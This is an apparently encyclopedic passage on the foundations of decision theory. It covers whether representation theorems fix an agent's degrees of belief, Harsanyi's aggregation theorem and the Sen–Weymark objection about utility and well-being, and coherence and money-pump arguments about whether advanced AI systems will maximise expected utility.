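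The uniqueness in the theorem means that only one probability function produces the agent's preferences through the expected utility formula. A different measure of belief can still produce the same preferences through a different formula, so the theorem doesn't exclude Maurice.

The premise can also fail without any unusual arithmetic. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him the probabilities and utilities he had before the blow, which no longer match his beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to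 representing a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller.

The theorem does not show that such a Holmes is impossible. To argue that he is, one would need a further claim about the nature of belief, such as that beliefs and desires are whatever produces preferences in the right way.

### Five versions of one ranking

Edward Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* extends Zynda's example with five alternatives to expected utility that all reproduce the preferences of a single maximiser. In one, the scaled version, every degree of belief is ten times the probability, so every expected utility is ten times as large and the ranking stays the same. Another, the affine version, is Maurice's.

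#### Multiplying instead of adding

In the multiplicative version, the agent's degree of belief in an event with probability p is c = 10^p, so it is 1 for an impossible event and 10 for a certain one. When two events cannot both happen, the agent multiplies its degrees of belief in them to get its degree of belief that one or the other will happen, since 10^p × 10^q = 10^(p+q).

The agent scores an act by raising each event's degree of belief to the power of the utility that the act yields there, and then multiplying the results:

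∏ c(E)^u(E) = ∏ 10^(p(E) × u(E)) = 10^(Σ p(E) × u(E)) = 10^EU

The score is an increasing transformation of expected utility, so the ranking is the same. For example, the agent believes to degree 10^½, or about 3.16, that the die will show an even number. Its score for the first act in the table is that number raised to the tenth power, or 100,000. The second act also scores 100,000, and an act that is certain to give the middle outcome scores 10,000.

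#### Beliefs and attitudes to risk

Rank-dependent utility theory adds a risk function r to the agent's utilities and degrees of belief. This function describes how much weight the agent gives to its chances of doing better. As in Choquet expected utility, the agent starts from an act's lowest utility and adds weighted steps up, but the weight of each step is r(c) instead of c, where c is the agent's degree of belief that it will get at least that far. The function r rises from 0 to 1 as c does. If r(c) = c for every c and the degrees of belief are probabilities, the result is ordinary expected utility.

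An agent can have different beliefs from a maximiser but the same preferences if its risk function undoes the difference in beliefs. Suppose its degrees of belief are the squares of the maximiser's probabilities, and its risk function is the square root. The agent believes to degree 0.25 that the die will show an even number, and the square root turns this back into 0.5, so the first act scores 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. It believes to degree 1/36 that the die will show a six, and the square root turns this back into ⅙, so the second act scores 4 + ⅙ × 6 = 5. The agent is less confident than Leonard in every uncertain event but more willing to take risks, and the two differences cancel out.

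#### Utilities that depend on the state

In Savage's theory, the utility of an outcome is the same in every state of the world. State-dependent utility theory drops this assumption, so an agent can care more about a prize in some states than in others.

Let c be any probability function that gives a positive probability to every state that p does. Define the utility of outcome x in state s as

v(x, s) = (p(s)/c(s)) × u(x)

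When the agent multiplies this utility by c(s), the two c(s) terms cancel and leave p(s) × u(x). Summing this over the states gives the original expected utility.

Suppose the agent is convinced the die is loaded, with a 50% chance of a six and a 10% chance of each other face. To match Leonard's preferences, it must value outcomes at a third of their usual utility if the die shows a six and at five thirds of it otherwise. The first act then scores 0.5 × 10/3 from the six and 0.1 × 50/3 from each of the two and the four, for a total of 5. This agent thinks a six is five times as likely as a one but cares only a fifth as much about the prize if a six comes up, so it is indifferent between a prize on a six and the same prize on a one.

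Assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state may not settle the probabilities either, because the assumption depends on which prizes count as the same. Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and an agent is indifferent between a dollar in the first case and a dollar in the second. If a dollar has the same utility in both cases, the agent thinks they are equally likely. But the agent is also indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second. If a yen has the same utility in both cases and utility is linear in yen, the agent thinks the first case is twice as likely as the second.

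### When two versions describe the same mind

Some of the five versions may be different ways of writing down the same beliefs, just as metres and inches give different numbers for the same length. The scaled version is an easy case, but Elliott argues that the affine and multiplicative versions also belong in this group.

He starts with the measurement of length. Normally, the length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths. One could instead record a rod of x metres as 10^x and multiply. Rods of 3 and 4 metres would then be recorded as 1,000 and 10,000, and their combined length as 10,000,000. The new scale is awkward but contains the same information.

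The formula for a physical law has to change when the scale of measurement changes. Hooke's law states that the force needed to stretch a spring is F = kx, where x is the distance stretched and k is the stiffness. If we replaced x with 10^x and changed nothing else, the formula would wrongly imply that even an unstretched spring needs a force of k. If we also record force as 10^F, the correct formula is 10^F = (10^x)^k. Elliott sees Maurice's subtraction of u as a similar adjustment to the formula to suit a different scale of belief.

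A test is still needed to separate a change of scale from a change of mind. Elliott treats a decision theory as a formula for scoring acts, together with a list of the inputs it allows, such as degrees of belief and utilities. Two theories with the same number of inputs have the same structure if they meet two conditions:

- For each input, a single reversible rule turns every value in one theory into the corresponding value in the other.
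- For every permitted combination of inputs, the original inputs and their translations produce the same preferences.

The rule for translating beliefs cannot depend on the agent's utilities, and the rule for translating utilities cannot depend on the agent's beliefs. Expected utility theory treats beliefs and utilities as independent causes of preference, so any permitted beliefs can go with any utilities, and separate translation rules preserve this independence.

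The scaled, affine and multiplicative versions replace each probability p with 10p, 9p + 1 and 10^p respectively, and leave the utilities unchanged. Each gives the same preferences as the original probabilities and utilities, whatever those are.

The state-dependent version fails because no single rule can turn the same utility into two different numbers. For the agent with the loaded die, a utility of 10 becomes 10/3 if the die shows a six and 50/3 otherwise. The state-dependent theory also allows preferences that expected utility theory does not, such as preferring prize x to prize y in one state and y to x in another.

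The rank-dependent version has an extra input, the risk function, so Elliott extends the test. The natural way to represent Leonard in rank-dependent theory is to give him his own probabilities and a risk function that leaves them unchanged. The agent with beliefs of p² and a square-root risk function is then a different person, with different beliefs and a real taste for risk. Elliott also considers a reading on which p² and the square root together make up what expected utility theory calls belief. Even then, p² alone is only part of what Leonard's probabilities represent.

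A theory can square the probabilities and still pass the test. It would pass if everyone's degrees of belief c were p² and everyone's score were Σ √c × u, because the square root would then be part of the formula. In rank-dependent theory, the square root is the individual agent's risk function, and another agent with the same beliefs could have a different one. So before Elliott's test can compare two agents, one must decide which theory each of them falls under, and their preferences alone are not enough to decide this.

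### What the numbers stand for

The importance of Zynda's example depends on what a degree of belief is. Constructivists hold that preferences are fundamental and that probabilities and utilities only describe patterns in them. The philosopher Patrick Maher, whom Christensen quotes, calls probabilities and utilities "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On this view all five versions are equivalent to expected utility, because they describe the same preferences.

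Realists hold that degrees of belief exist independently of preferences and help to cause them, but they disagree about how much of the numerical description is real. The strictest position, which Elliott calls *numerical realism*, is that at most one set of numbers is correct. Numerical realists must say that multiplying every degree of belief by 10 describes a different mind, even though it leaves the ranking unchanged under the same formula. Few decision theorists hold the corresponding view about utility, since they accept that positive affine transformations make no difference. By the same reasoning, using 1 for certainty looks like a convention. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also suggests this by asking what it would mean to believe something to degree 7.

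Alan Hájek, in a 2008 paper on arguments about probabilism, asked why anyone should favour Leonard's numbers over Maurice's. He considered the answer that the two are equivalent descriptions. His reply, which he called "flat-footed", was that probabilism is defined by the standard axioms of probability, which Maurice's measure violates because it is not additive.

Elliott objects that the axioms apply to functions, and a person's beliefs are not a function, so probabilism should mean that some probability function accurately represents a rational person's beliefs. Maurice can meet this requirement even though b is not a probability function, because p might also represent his beliefs. Hájek's reply works only if at most one representation can be accurate, a view called numerical realism. Elliott seems right about this, and it weakens Zynda's example. If b and p are two scales for the same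 beliefs, Maurice is not a counterexample to Representation Accuracy, though the agent with the loaded die still is.

#### Is only the order real?

Zynda's own solution was to treat as real only what all the equivalent representations have in common, which he concluded is just the order of the agent's degrees of belief. It could then be a fact that an agent thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that it thinks rain twice as likely. Probabilism would consist only of rules about comparisons. For example, an agent that thinks A more likely than B must also think "A or C" more likely than "B or C", provided C is incompatible with both A and B.

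Meacham and Weisberg reply that the order leaves out too much. People hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. They would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, presumably because those probabilities are closer together. We also can't use an order to say that one person is more confident of something than another person is.

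The order of events by probability does not determine an agent's preferences either. Suppose one spectator gives three horses chances of 60%, 25% and 15%, and another gives them 70%, 20% and 10%. Both rank all events in the same order, including combinations such as "the second or third horse wins". But if each maximises expected utility, the first prefers a sure utility of 6.5 to a bet that yields 10 if the favourite wins and 0 otherwise, while the second prefers the bet. Elliott therefore looks for the extra structure in how belief trades off against utility.

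He also rejects the principle that only common features are real. Lengths add on the ordinary scale but not on the multiplicative one, yet nobody concludes that addition is uninformative about length. Taken literally, Zynda's principle would not even preserve the order of outcomes by likelihood, because the agent with the loaded die has the same preferences as Leonard but thinks a six more likely than a one, while Leonard thinks them equally likely.

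### Supplying the missing premise

The simplest way to defend Representation Accuracy is to define degrees of belief by preferences. Frank Ramsey proposed such a definition, in which a person's degree of belief in a proposition is the fraction by which they multiply the goods and bads that depend on whether it is true.

Christensen objects that beliefs do much more than guide choices. An athlete may perform badly because she has little confidence of success. Patients often improve because they believe they are taking effective medicine, and no preference of theirs explains the improvement. A film character becomes more afraid as he becomes more confident that a stranger is in the house. A definition of belief based on preferences alone would not explain why being disposed to bet on an intruder goes along with fearing one. Christensen adds that a creature with no preferences at all could still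 use evidence to form stronger and weaker beliefs. A constructivist can deny this, but the other examples are ordinary facts about people.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that if Representation Accuracy is a claim about human psychology, the evidence for it is poor. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although the saving is the same. Several rival theories predict choices better than expected utility theory, so it doesn't help to say that the theory is approximately true. Nor does it help to restrict the claim to agents whose preferences satisfy all the axioms, because nobody has studied such agents and there is no evidence about what their beliefs would be like.

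If Representation Accuracy is instead true by definition, the advice to maximise expected utility is empty. People whose preferences violate the axioms have no degrees of belief or utilities in the defined sense, so the advice does not apply to them, and everyone else follows it automatically.

#### A norm in place of a definition

Christensen keeps the argument for probabilism but replaces Representation Accuracy with a norm he calls Informed Preference. Under this norm, a rational agent would rather have a prize depend on B happening than on A happening exactly when it thinks B is more probable than A. Agents can violate the norm, as the injured Holmes does, but they are then irrational.

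According to Meacham and Weisberg, the new argument is invalid. Informed Preference constrains only the order of an agent's degrees of belief, and many measures that are not probabilities have the right order. Their example is 1/(1−p) − 2, which is −1 for an impossible event, 0 for an event with probability ½ and 8 for one with probability 0.9. Maurice's believabilities are another example, since he always prefers a prize on the event with the higher b.

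Elliott's account gives Christensen a partial defence. If Maurice's numbers are only another scale, it doesn't matter that Informed Preference fails to exclude them. But this defence depends on a view about what degrees of belief are, and Christensen hoped to do without one.

Informed Preference also faces a problem with state-dependent utility. The agent with the loaded die violates the norm because it thinks a six more probable than a one but is indifferent between a prize on each. Yet its indifference is reasonable if the prize really matters a fifth as much to it when a six comes up as when a one does. The norm is therefore plausible only for prizes that are equally good in either event.

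#### Probabilities for imperfect agents

In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, Neth (2025) tries to measure degrees of belief without assuming that people maximise expected utility. In one experiment he describes, most people preferred a gamble with a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96 to one with a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The gamble they turned down gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount. The choice is a mistake, but it is hardly a reason to think that the people who made it have no degrees of belief.

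Neth therefore looks only at simple bets that yield a better prize if some event happens and a worse one otherwise. As Savage did, Neth uses the agent's preferences between these bets to infer which events it thinks more likely. With enough such comparisons, and some conditions on them, exactly one probability function fits the agent's judgements. The agent's preferences among other options can still violate expected utility theory, so it could learn something new from advice to maximise expected utility.

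This method answers the complaint that the theory is no use to people who need advice. But it does not show that Leonard's scale is the right one, since Maurice's believabilities fit the same comparisons. Neth himself suggests that the comparisons may be real and the numbers only a way of describing them. The method would also give the wrong result for the agent with the loaded die, because that agent's simple bets are the same as Leonard's.

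### Starting from probabilities and utilities

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, takes an agent's probabilities and utilities as given and works out what the agent ought to prefer, reversing the usual order. For the probabilities, he relies on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Given certain assumptions about how to measure closeness to the truth, if an agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, some other set is closer to the truth whatever happens. Joyce makes this argument without mentioning bets or preferences between acts.

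Easwaran then builds up the agent's preferences from three principles:

- Dominance: prefer an act that yields a better outcome in every state.
- Correspondence: be indifferent between two acts if one can match up their states, preserving probabilities, so that the acts yield the same outcome in matching states.
- Trade-off: be indifferent between two acts if one is better by some amount in one event, worse by the same amount in an equally probable event, and just as good in all other states.

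The die example shows how these work together. The first act yields 10 on an even number and 0 on an odd one. Moving 5 units of utility from the even numbers to the odd ones gives 5 in every state, and by the trade-off principle the agent should be indifferent to the change. The second act yields 10 on a six and 4 otherwise. Moving one unit from the six to each of the other faces also gives 5 in every state, so the agent should be indifferent between the two acts. By dominance, it should prefer both to a sure 4. This reasoning gives the same result as Leonard's without multiplying any probability by a utility.

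The method cannot produce contradictory preferences between acts like these. A trade-off leaves expected utility unchanged and dominance raises it, so no chain of steps can lead from an act back to itself with a strict preference along the way. Easwaran proves that if probabilities and utilities are numbers, the principles yield every preference that expected utility theory requires between acts with finite expected utility. They also rank some acts that have no finite expected utility. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and gets 2ⁿ units of utility if this takes n tosses. Easwaran's principles rank a version that gives 2ⁿ + 1 units above the original, although both games have infinite expected utility.

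They would also give Maurice the same preferences as Leonard. The trade-off principle requires only that two events be equally probable, and events with the same p have the same b. This supports Elliott's claim that the two men's numbers contain the same information.

The argument depends heavily on the trade-off principle, which is open to dispute. Moving 5 units from the even numbers to the odd ones removes all the risk from the first act. Someone who dislikes risk in utility itself would welcome this change rather than be indifferent to it. Easwaran suggests that a modified trade-off principle could accommodate such people without rebuilding the theory. He leaves open what makes one difference in utility equal to another, and admits that answering this might lead back to a representation theorem.

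His approach avoids Representation Accuracy because he never infers beliefs from preferences. For the same reason, he can criticise Holmes after the injury. Holmes's preferences are consistent with each other, but they do not fit his new beliefs and desires.

### A fact about preferences or about their causes

"This agent maximises expected utility" can mean that some probabilities and utilities fit its preferences, or that its actual beliefs and desires produce its preferences in the way the formula describes. Both are true of Leonard, but only the first is true of Holmes after his injury and of the agents with rank-dependent and state-dependent utilities.

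The second claim does not require the agent to do any arithmetic. Elliott points out that multiplying and then adding is only one way that beliefs and utilities could determine preferences as the formula describes. The claim could also be true of someone who reached the same preferences by Easwaran's trade-offs or by practised judgement.

The difference can show up when an agent learns something. Suppose all the agents in the die example learn for certain that the die is fair, and adjust only their beliefs. Leonard's preferences do not change, because he already thought the die was fair. Maurice's preferences do not change either, because his believabilities already matched a fair die on his own scale.

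Before the news, all four agents would have made the same choices from every menu. The agent that thought the die was loaded now lowers its probability for a six from 50% to about 17%. It still cares only a fifth as much about prizes when a six comes up, so it now strictly prefers a prize on a one to the same prize on a six. The agent with the square-root risk function raises its degree of belief in an even number from 0.25 to 0.5. Its scores for the two acts were both 5. The first rises to √0.5 × 10, about 7.1, and the second to 4 + √(1/6) × 6, about 6.4, so it now prefers the first act.

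Such changes are evidence about what produces an agent's preferences, but an observer could always suppose that the agent's tastes changed along with its beliefs. To rule that out, the observer would need other evidence, perhaps of the kinds Christensen describes, such as what the agent fears or expects.

Meacham and Weisberg object to the weaker claim that rational agents behave *as if* they maximised expected utility. They argue that it just restates the requirement that preferences satisfy the axioms. It also permits behaviour that the usual advice would condemn. In their example, drinking a glass of old whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, given his own beliefs and desires, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. He still behaves as if he maximised expected utility, as long as his preferences fit those of some imaginary puritan.

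## Whether von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures how good things are

The utilities that fit an agent's preferences may differ from how good the outcomes are for the agent, just as the probabilities that fit them may differ from its actual beliefs. *Lessons from economics* points out that economists define utility as the value of a function that represents a person's preferences, and utility in this sense need not be the person's good. The difference matters in ethics because John Harsanyi used expected utility theory to argue for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being.

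### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem is about the members of a group and a social observer, who ranks lotteries by how good they are for the group as a whole. Suppose that every member's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and that the observer's do too. Suppose also that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the members are, a condition that economists call Pareto indifference. If the expectations of U₁ to Uₙ represent the members' preferences and the expectation of W represents the observer's, then there are numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that

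W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

For a group of one, this is the straight-line result proved earlier.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an intuitive proof for two people who receive fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. Let W be 0 when both get a coconut, and compare two lotteries that depend on a fair coin:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
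|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | both get a coconut |
| Separately | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Each person has the same chances in both lotteries, so both people are indifferent and the observer must be too. Setting the two expected utilities equal and doubling them gives

W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry)

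The value of the joint outcome is therefore the sum of a part for Ann and a part for Bob. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut either way, he is indifferent as well, so W(apple, coconut) is 0.7 × W(banana, coconut). On a scale where a coconut has utility 0 and a banana 1, Ann's utility for an apple is 0.7, and her weight is W(banana, coconut). The same reasoning gives Bob's weight.

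This proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's own proof relied on a similar assumption without stating it, but other proofs don't need it.

The weights can have any sign. An observer who ranks lotteries by Ann's expected utility minus Bob's satisfies Pareto indifference, even though this observer counts whatever is good for Bob as bad. To exclude such observers, Mongin and Pivato add the strict Pareto condition, that the observer prefers one lottery to another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Some set of positive weights then represents the observer's preferences. A set with a negative weight may also represent them. For example, if Ann and Bob have the same utility function, weights of 3 and −1 give the same total as weights of 1 and 1.

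Positive weights do not show that everyone counts equally. Multiplying Ann's utilities by 10 and dividing her weight by 10 changes nothing in the observer's ranking, so the size of a weight means little until the utility scales are fixed. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Swapping Ann's and Bob's levels then never changes the weighted total, so their weighted utility functions can differ only by a constant, and the same function of well-being can be used for everyone.

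The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that it fails in Savage's theory, where people can have different probabilities. If two people have different utility functions and different probabilities, and agree about at least one pair of acts, no observer can satisfy both Savage's axioms and the Pareto conditions.

### The objection of Sen and Weymark

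The sum in Harsanyi's theorem is of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that nothing in Harsanyi's argument connects these utilities to well-being. Weymark (1991) developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

The axioms fix a preference ordering over lotteries, and any increasing transformation of expected utility represents that ordering. If three outcomes have utilities of 0, 4 and 10, the step from the worst to the middle looks smaller than the step from the middle to the best. But the square root of expected utility ranks all lotteries in the same order and gives the outcomes values of 0, 2 and about 3.2, so the first step looks larger. The agent's preferences are the same on both scales, so they are not enough to determine which step matters more to the agent's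 well-being.

Sen also complained that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" whose sum could be shown to be social welfare. Broome's *Utilitarianism and expected utility* (1987) reinterpreted the theorem to be about what is good for people instead of what they prefer. That removes the worry that people may prefer what is bad for them, but an ordering of lotteries by goodness still leaves open the same choice of scales.

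The choice affects which distributions count as best. Suppose well-being has its own scale, and each person's utility is the square root of her well-being. The table compares three distributions of well-being between two people. It also covers the case where utility is the square of well-being.

| Distribution | Total well-being | Total utility if u = √w | Total utility if u = w² |
|---|---|---|---|
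| (9, 1) | 10 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 81 + 1 = 82 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | about 4.47 | 50 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 32 |

A utilitarian prefers (9, 1) to (4, 4). If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, an observer who adds up utilities is indifferent between the two and prefers (5, 5) to both. This observer satisfies every premise of Harsanyi's theorem but is a prioritarian, someone who thinks that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to a person who is worse off. If utility is instead the square of well-being, the observer favours the better off. The premises are therefore compatible with all three rankings.

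They do, however, rule out combining caution about risk in well-being with neutrality about inequality in it. Anyone with square-root utility finds an even chance of 9 or 1 as good as 4 for sure, since both have an expected utility of 2. The observer ranks (9, 1) and (4, 4) equally for the same reason. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links the right attitude to risk in well-being with the right attitude to inequality in it, so caution about risk goes with priority for the worse off, and neutrality about risk goes with utilitarianism. This link holds however the argument about utilitarianism is settled.

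The objection shows that utility might not measure well-being, which is weaker than showing that it doesn't. Mongin and Pivato complain that the fiercest critics confuse the two claims. Extra assumptions could still connect utility with well-being, and most replies to Sen try to provide them.

### Neutrality about risk

Harsanyi denied that there was a gap. He replied that Sen was willing to represent people's interests by their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities but unwilling to call these utilities a measure of welfare. He called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". His reply misses the point of the square-root example, in which the ranking is not the utilitarian one, whatever the utilities are called.

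A more direct answer is to adopt what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one lottery is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as high. Well-being would then be one of the functions whose expectation ranks lotteries by how good they are for the person. All such functions are positive affine transformations of each other, so adding up utility would amount to adding up well-being.

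Under this hypothesis, the prioritarian observer would violate the Pareto condition. Suppose Ann can have a well-being of 4.5 for sure or an even chance of 9 or 1, and nobody else is affected. The gamble is better for her, because its expected well-being is 5. But the observer values the gamble at 2 and the sure 4.5 at √4.5, or about 2.12, and so prefers the sure 4.5.

Bernoulli's hypothesis is hard to accept because it makes an even chance of doubling or losing all one's well-being exactly as good as keeping what one has. Broome grants that the hypothesis is implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Given the theorem and impartiality, everyone must have the same attitude to risk in well-being, and neutrality stands out as the symmetrical choice. This is a reason to prefer neutrality to any particular degree of caution, but someone convinced that caution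 is right is unlikely to give it up for the sake of symmetry. *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (Broome 1992) also argues for the hypothesis indirectly, by extending Harsanyi's reasoning from different people to different times.

### The special form of expected utility

Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse argue that expected utility theory contains mixing as well as a preference ordering. People normally measure length on a scale where the lengths of rods laid end to end add up. Similarly, one might require the score of a mixture to be the average of the scores of its parts. The square root of expected utility fails this requirement, as the square did earlier.

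In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepts that he and Sen had ignored this feature of the theory. He denies that it gives a compelling ethical reason to treat utility as cardinal, that is, to treat the relative sizes of differences in utility as significant. An earlier version of the paper extends the original objection to the fuller description of the theory, which includes mixing.

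The comparison with length shows why such an extension is possible. As with the multiplicative scale for rods, one can keep the square-root scores and change the rule for mixtures, so that a mixture's score is the square root of the average of its parts' squared scores. The square-root scale then describes both the ordering and the mixing correctly. Averaging the scores themselves is simpler, but that is no reason to think that the scale that allows it measures well-being.

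Broome also compares a lottery to a pair of scales. If an apple for sure is as good for someone as an even chance of a banana or a coconut, then a banana and a coconut in one pan balance two apples in the other. This suggests that the banana is as far above the apple in well-being as the apple is above the coconut. But if the person is cautious about risk, the two differences need not be equal. In the square-root example, 9 and 1 balance two 4s, although 9 is 5 above 4 and 1 is only 3 below it. Weymark finds that another of Broome's proposals needs a strength-of-preference relation, which compares how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not supply one.

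Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, describes a further strategy, which Weymark suggested and Risse developed at length. It starts from an account of well-being that does not depend on people's actual preferences. Risse bases his on idealised desires. Such an account could explain why some desires indicate what is good for a person. To answer Sen, it would also have to establish how much better one outcome is than another, without simply inferring this from choices between lotteries.

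### Starting from a utilitarian

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, take up Sen's demand for an independent concept of well-being. They begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being, measured without reference to risk. They initially assume only that each person's well-being and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility rank sure outcomes in the same order. They then suppose that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the axioms and Pareto indifference. Given continuity and enough variation between people, they prove that each person's well-being must be a positive affine transformation of her utility.

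The square-root example shows how the proof works. The utilitarian ranks (9, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 9) equally. By Harsanyi's theorem, any permitted extension to lotteries must rank sure outcomes by a₁√w₁ + a₂√w₂. Since (9, 1) and (1, 9) are tied, the two weights must equal some common value a. The value of (9, 1) is then 4a and the value of (5, 5) is about 4.47a. These outcomes are also tied, so a must be 0, which would make the utilitarian indifferent to everything. But the utilitarian prefers (5, 5) to (4, 4), so no permitted extension exists.

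Fleurbaey and Mongin present this as an answer to Sen, and do not claim to have justified utilitarianism. They see two ways to resist it. One is to deny that the extension has anything to do with utilitarian ethics, and the other is to reject the axioms or the Pareto condition for social choices under risk. They take the second more seriously, and it is open to a utilitarian who thinks people are too cautious. If Ann's utility is the square root of her well-being, she prefers a well-being of 4.5 for sure to an even chance of 9 or 1, while a utilitarian who maximises expected total well-being prefers that she take the gamble. The proof shows that utilitarians cannot both respect such preferences and keep Harsanyi's other premises, but it does not show that Ann's utility is linear in her well-being.

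### Does well-being have a scale of its own?

All these arguments assume that there is already a fact about how much better one outcome is for a person than another. Greaves (2017) doubts this in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, people could say which of two lives was better, but the word "well-being" did not settle which numerical scale they meant.

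Greaves's analogy is a delivery of cubic packages. Everyone can tell which of two packages is bigger, but there is no answer to whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide, because "twice as big" could refer to the side, the face or the volume. Choosing one meaning would make the question clear without contradicting anything people had said before. Greaves thinks Harsanyi did the same for well-being by tying it to von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. His theorem then gave an argument for utilitarianism, at least the version that allows unequal weights. On this view, Sen's question whether utility really measures well-being is about the meaning of a word, and Fleurbaey and Mongin's independent scale is uninterpreted mathematics.

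In the square-root example, this would mean that the levels numbered 9, 4 and 1 could equally well be numbered 3, 2 and 1. The prioritarian observer would then become a utilitarian without changing any preferences, and the apparent moral disagreement about the worse off would be a disagreement about labels.

The argument fails if well-being already has a different scale. Greaves considers a few candidates, such as counting the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states or measuring whatever in the brain produces happiness. She replies that such scales need not reflect how much a change matters to a person, whereas a scale based on the goodness of lotteries partly does. She holds her conclusion tentatively. She accepts that people ordinarily make some comparisons of size, for instance that $100 improves a poor person's life more than a comfortable person's, but many scales are consistent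 with that comparison.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a rival that relies on judgements of this kind. It ranks exchanges, such as giving up one life for a better one. An outcome is halfway between two others if moving from the lower one to it is as good as moving from it to the higher one. Repeating this gives quarters, eighths and eventually a full scale, without using probability. In the square-root example, someone who ranked exchanges by the original well-being scale would put 5 halfway between 1 and 9, while her choices between lotteries would imply that 4 is halfway. If people's judgements about exchanges are definite enough to favour 4 or 5, well-being has a scale that can differ from utility, and Sen's question has an answer. If the judgements are too vague to separate 4 from 5, Harsanyi was free to choose either scale.

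## Which conclusions about agents need maximisation

Harsanyi's theorem applies to anyone whose preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, however they reach their decisions. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have also used expected utility theory to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Some of their conclusions require an agent's preferences to satisfy all the axioms, while others hold for any agent with an EU-determined rule, even one that minimises expected utility or chooses at random.

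### Avoiding sure losses

The first premise of a coherence argument is that an agent whose preferences fit no expected utility function will, in some situation, choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another it could have chosen. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not do this. The conclusion is that their preferences will fit an expected utility function. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, citing a family of theorems in support.

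The usual illustration is a money pump, a series of trades that each appeal to the agent but together leave it with a loss. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, another to trade strawberry for chocolate, and a third to trade chocolate for vanilla. After three trades it has its vanilla back and is three pennies poorer. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets a demanding standard for such arguments. The agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the decision problem in advance.

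The ice cream pump works only on cyclic preferences. An agent that aims for an expected utility of 5 has transitive preferences, so exploiting it requires a pump that targets violations of independence. Suppose a coin toss will give this agent option A (EU 4) on heads and the worst outcome (EU 0) on tails, for an expected utility of 2.

1. Before the toss, a trader offers to replace A with C (EU 7), for a fee that lowers expected utility by 0.1 if the coin lands heads. The overall expected utility would rise to 0.5 × 6.9 = 3.45, which is closer to 5, so the agent accepts.
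2. If the coin lands heads, the trader offers to exchange C for A, for another fee of 0.1. The agent now compares 6.9 with 3.8. The second number is closer to 5, so it accepts again.

On tails, the agent is no worse off than if it had refused to trade. On heads, it has A minus two fees, which is further from its target than A alone. An expected utility maximiser would accept the first trade and refuse the second.

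The pump shows only that an agent with these preferences can lose. If the agent foresees the second trade, it will realise that accepting the first leads to an overall expected utility of 1.9, and will keep its original 2. It could also accept the first trade and resolve to refuse the second. Either way, it avoids the pump without becoming an expected utility maximiser, although keeping the 2 means giving up a result of 3.45 that it would have preferred before the toss.

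#### What the theorems say

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) argues that none of the theorems cited in these arguments proves the claim about losses. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage link axioms to expected utility, and neither is about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Under that assumption, the agent's policy maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every situation a positive probability if and only if no other policy does at least as well in every situation and better in some.

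Much therefore depends on completeness. In Thornley's example, an agent must choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still prefers neither after the dollar is added, it has a preferential gap, which completeness forbids.

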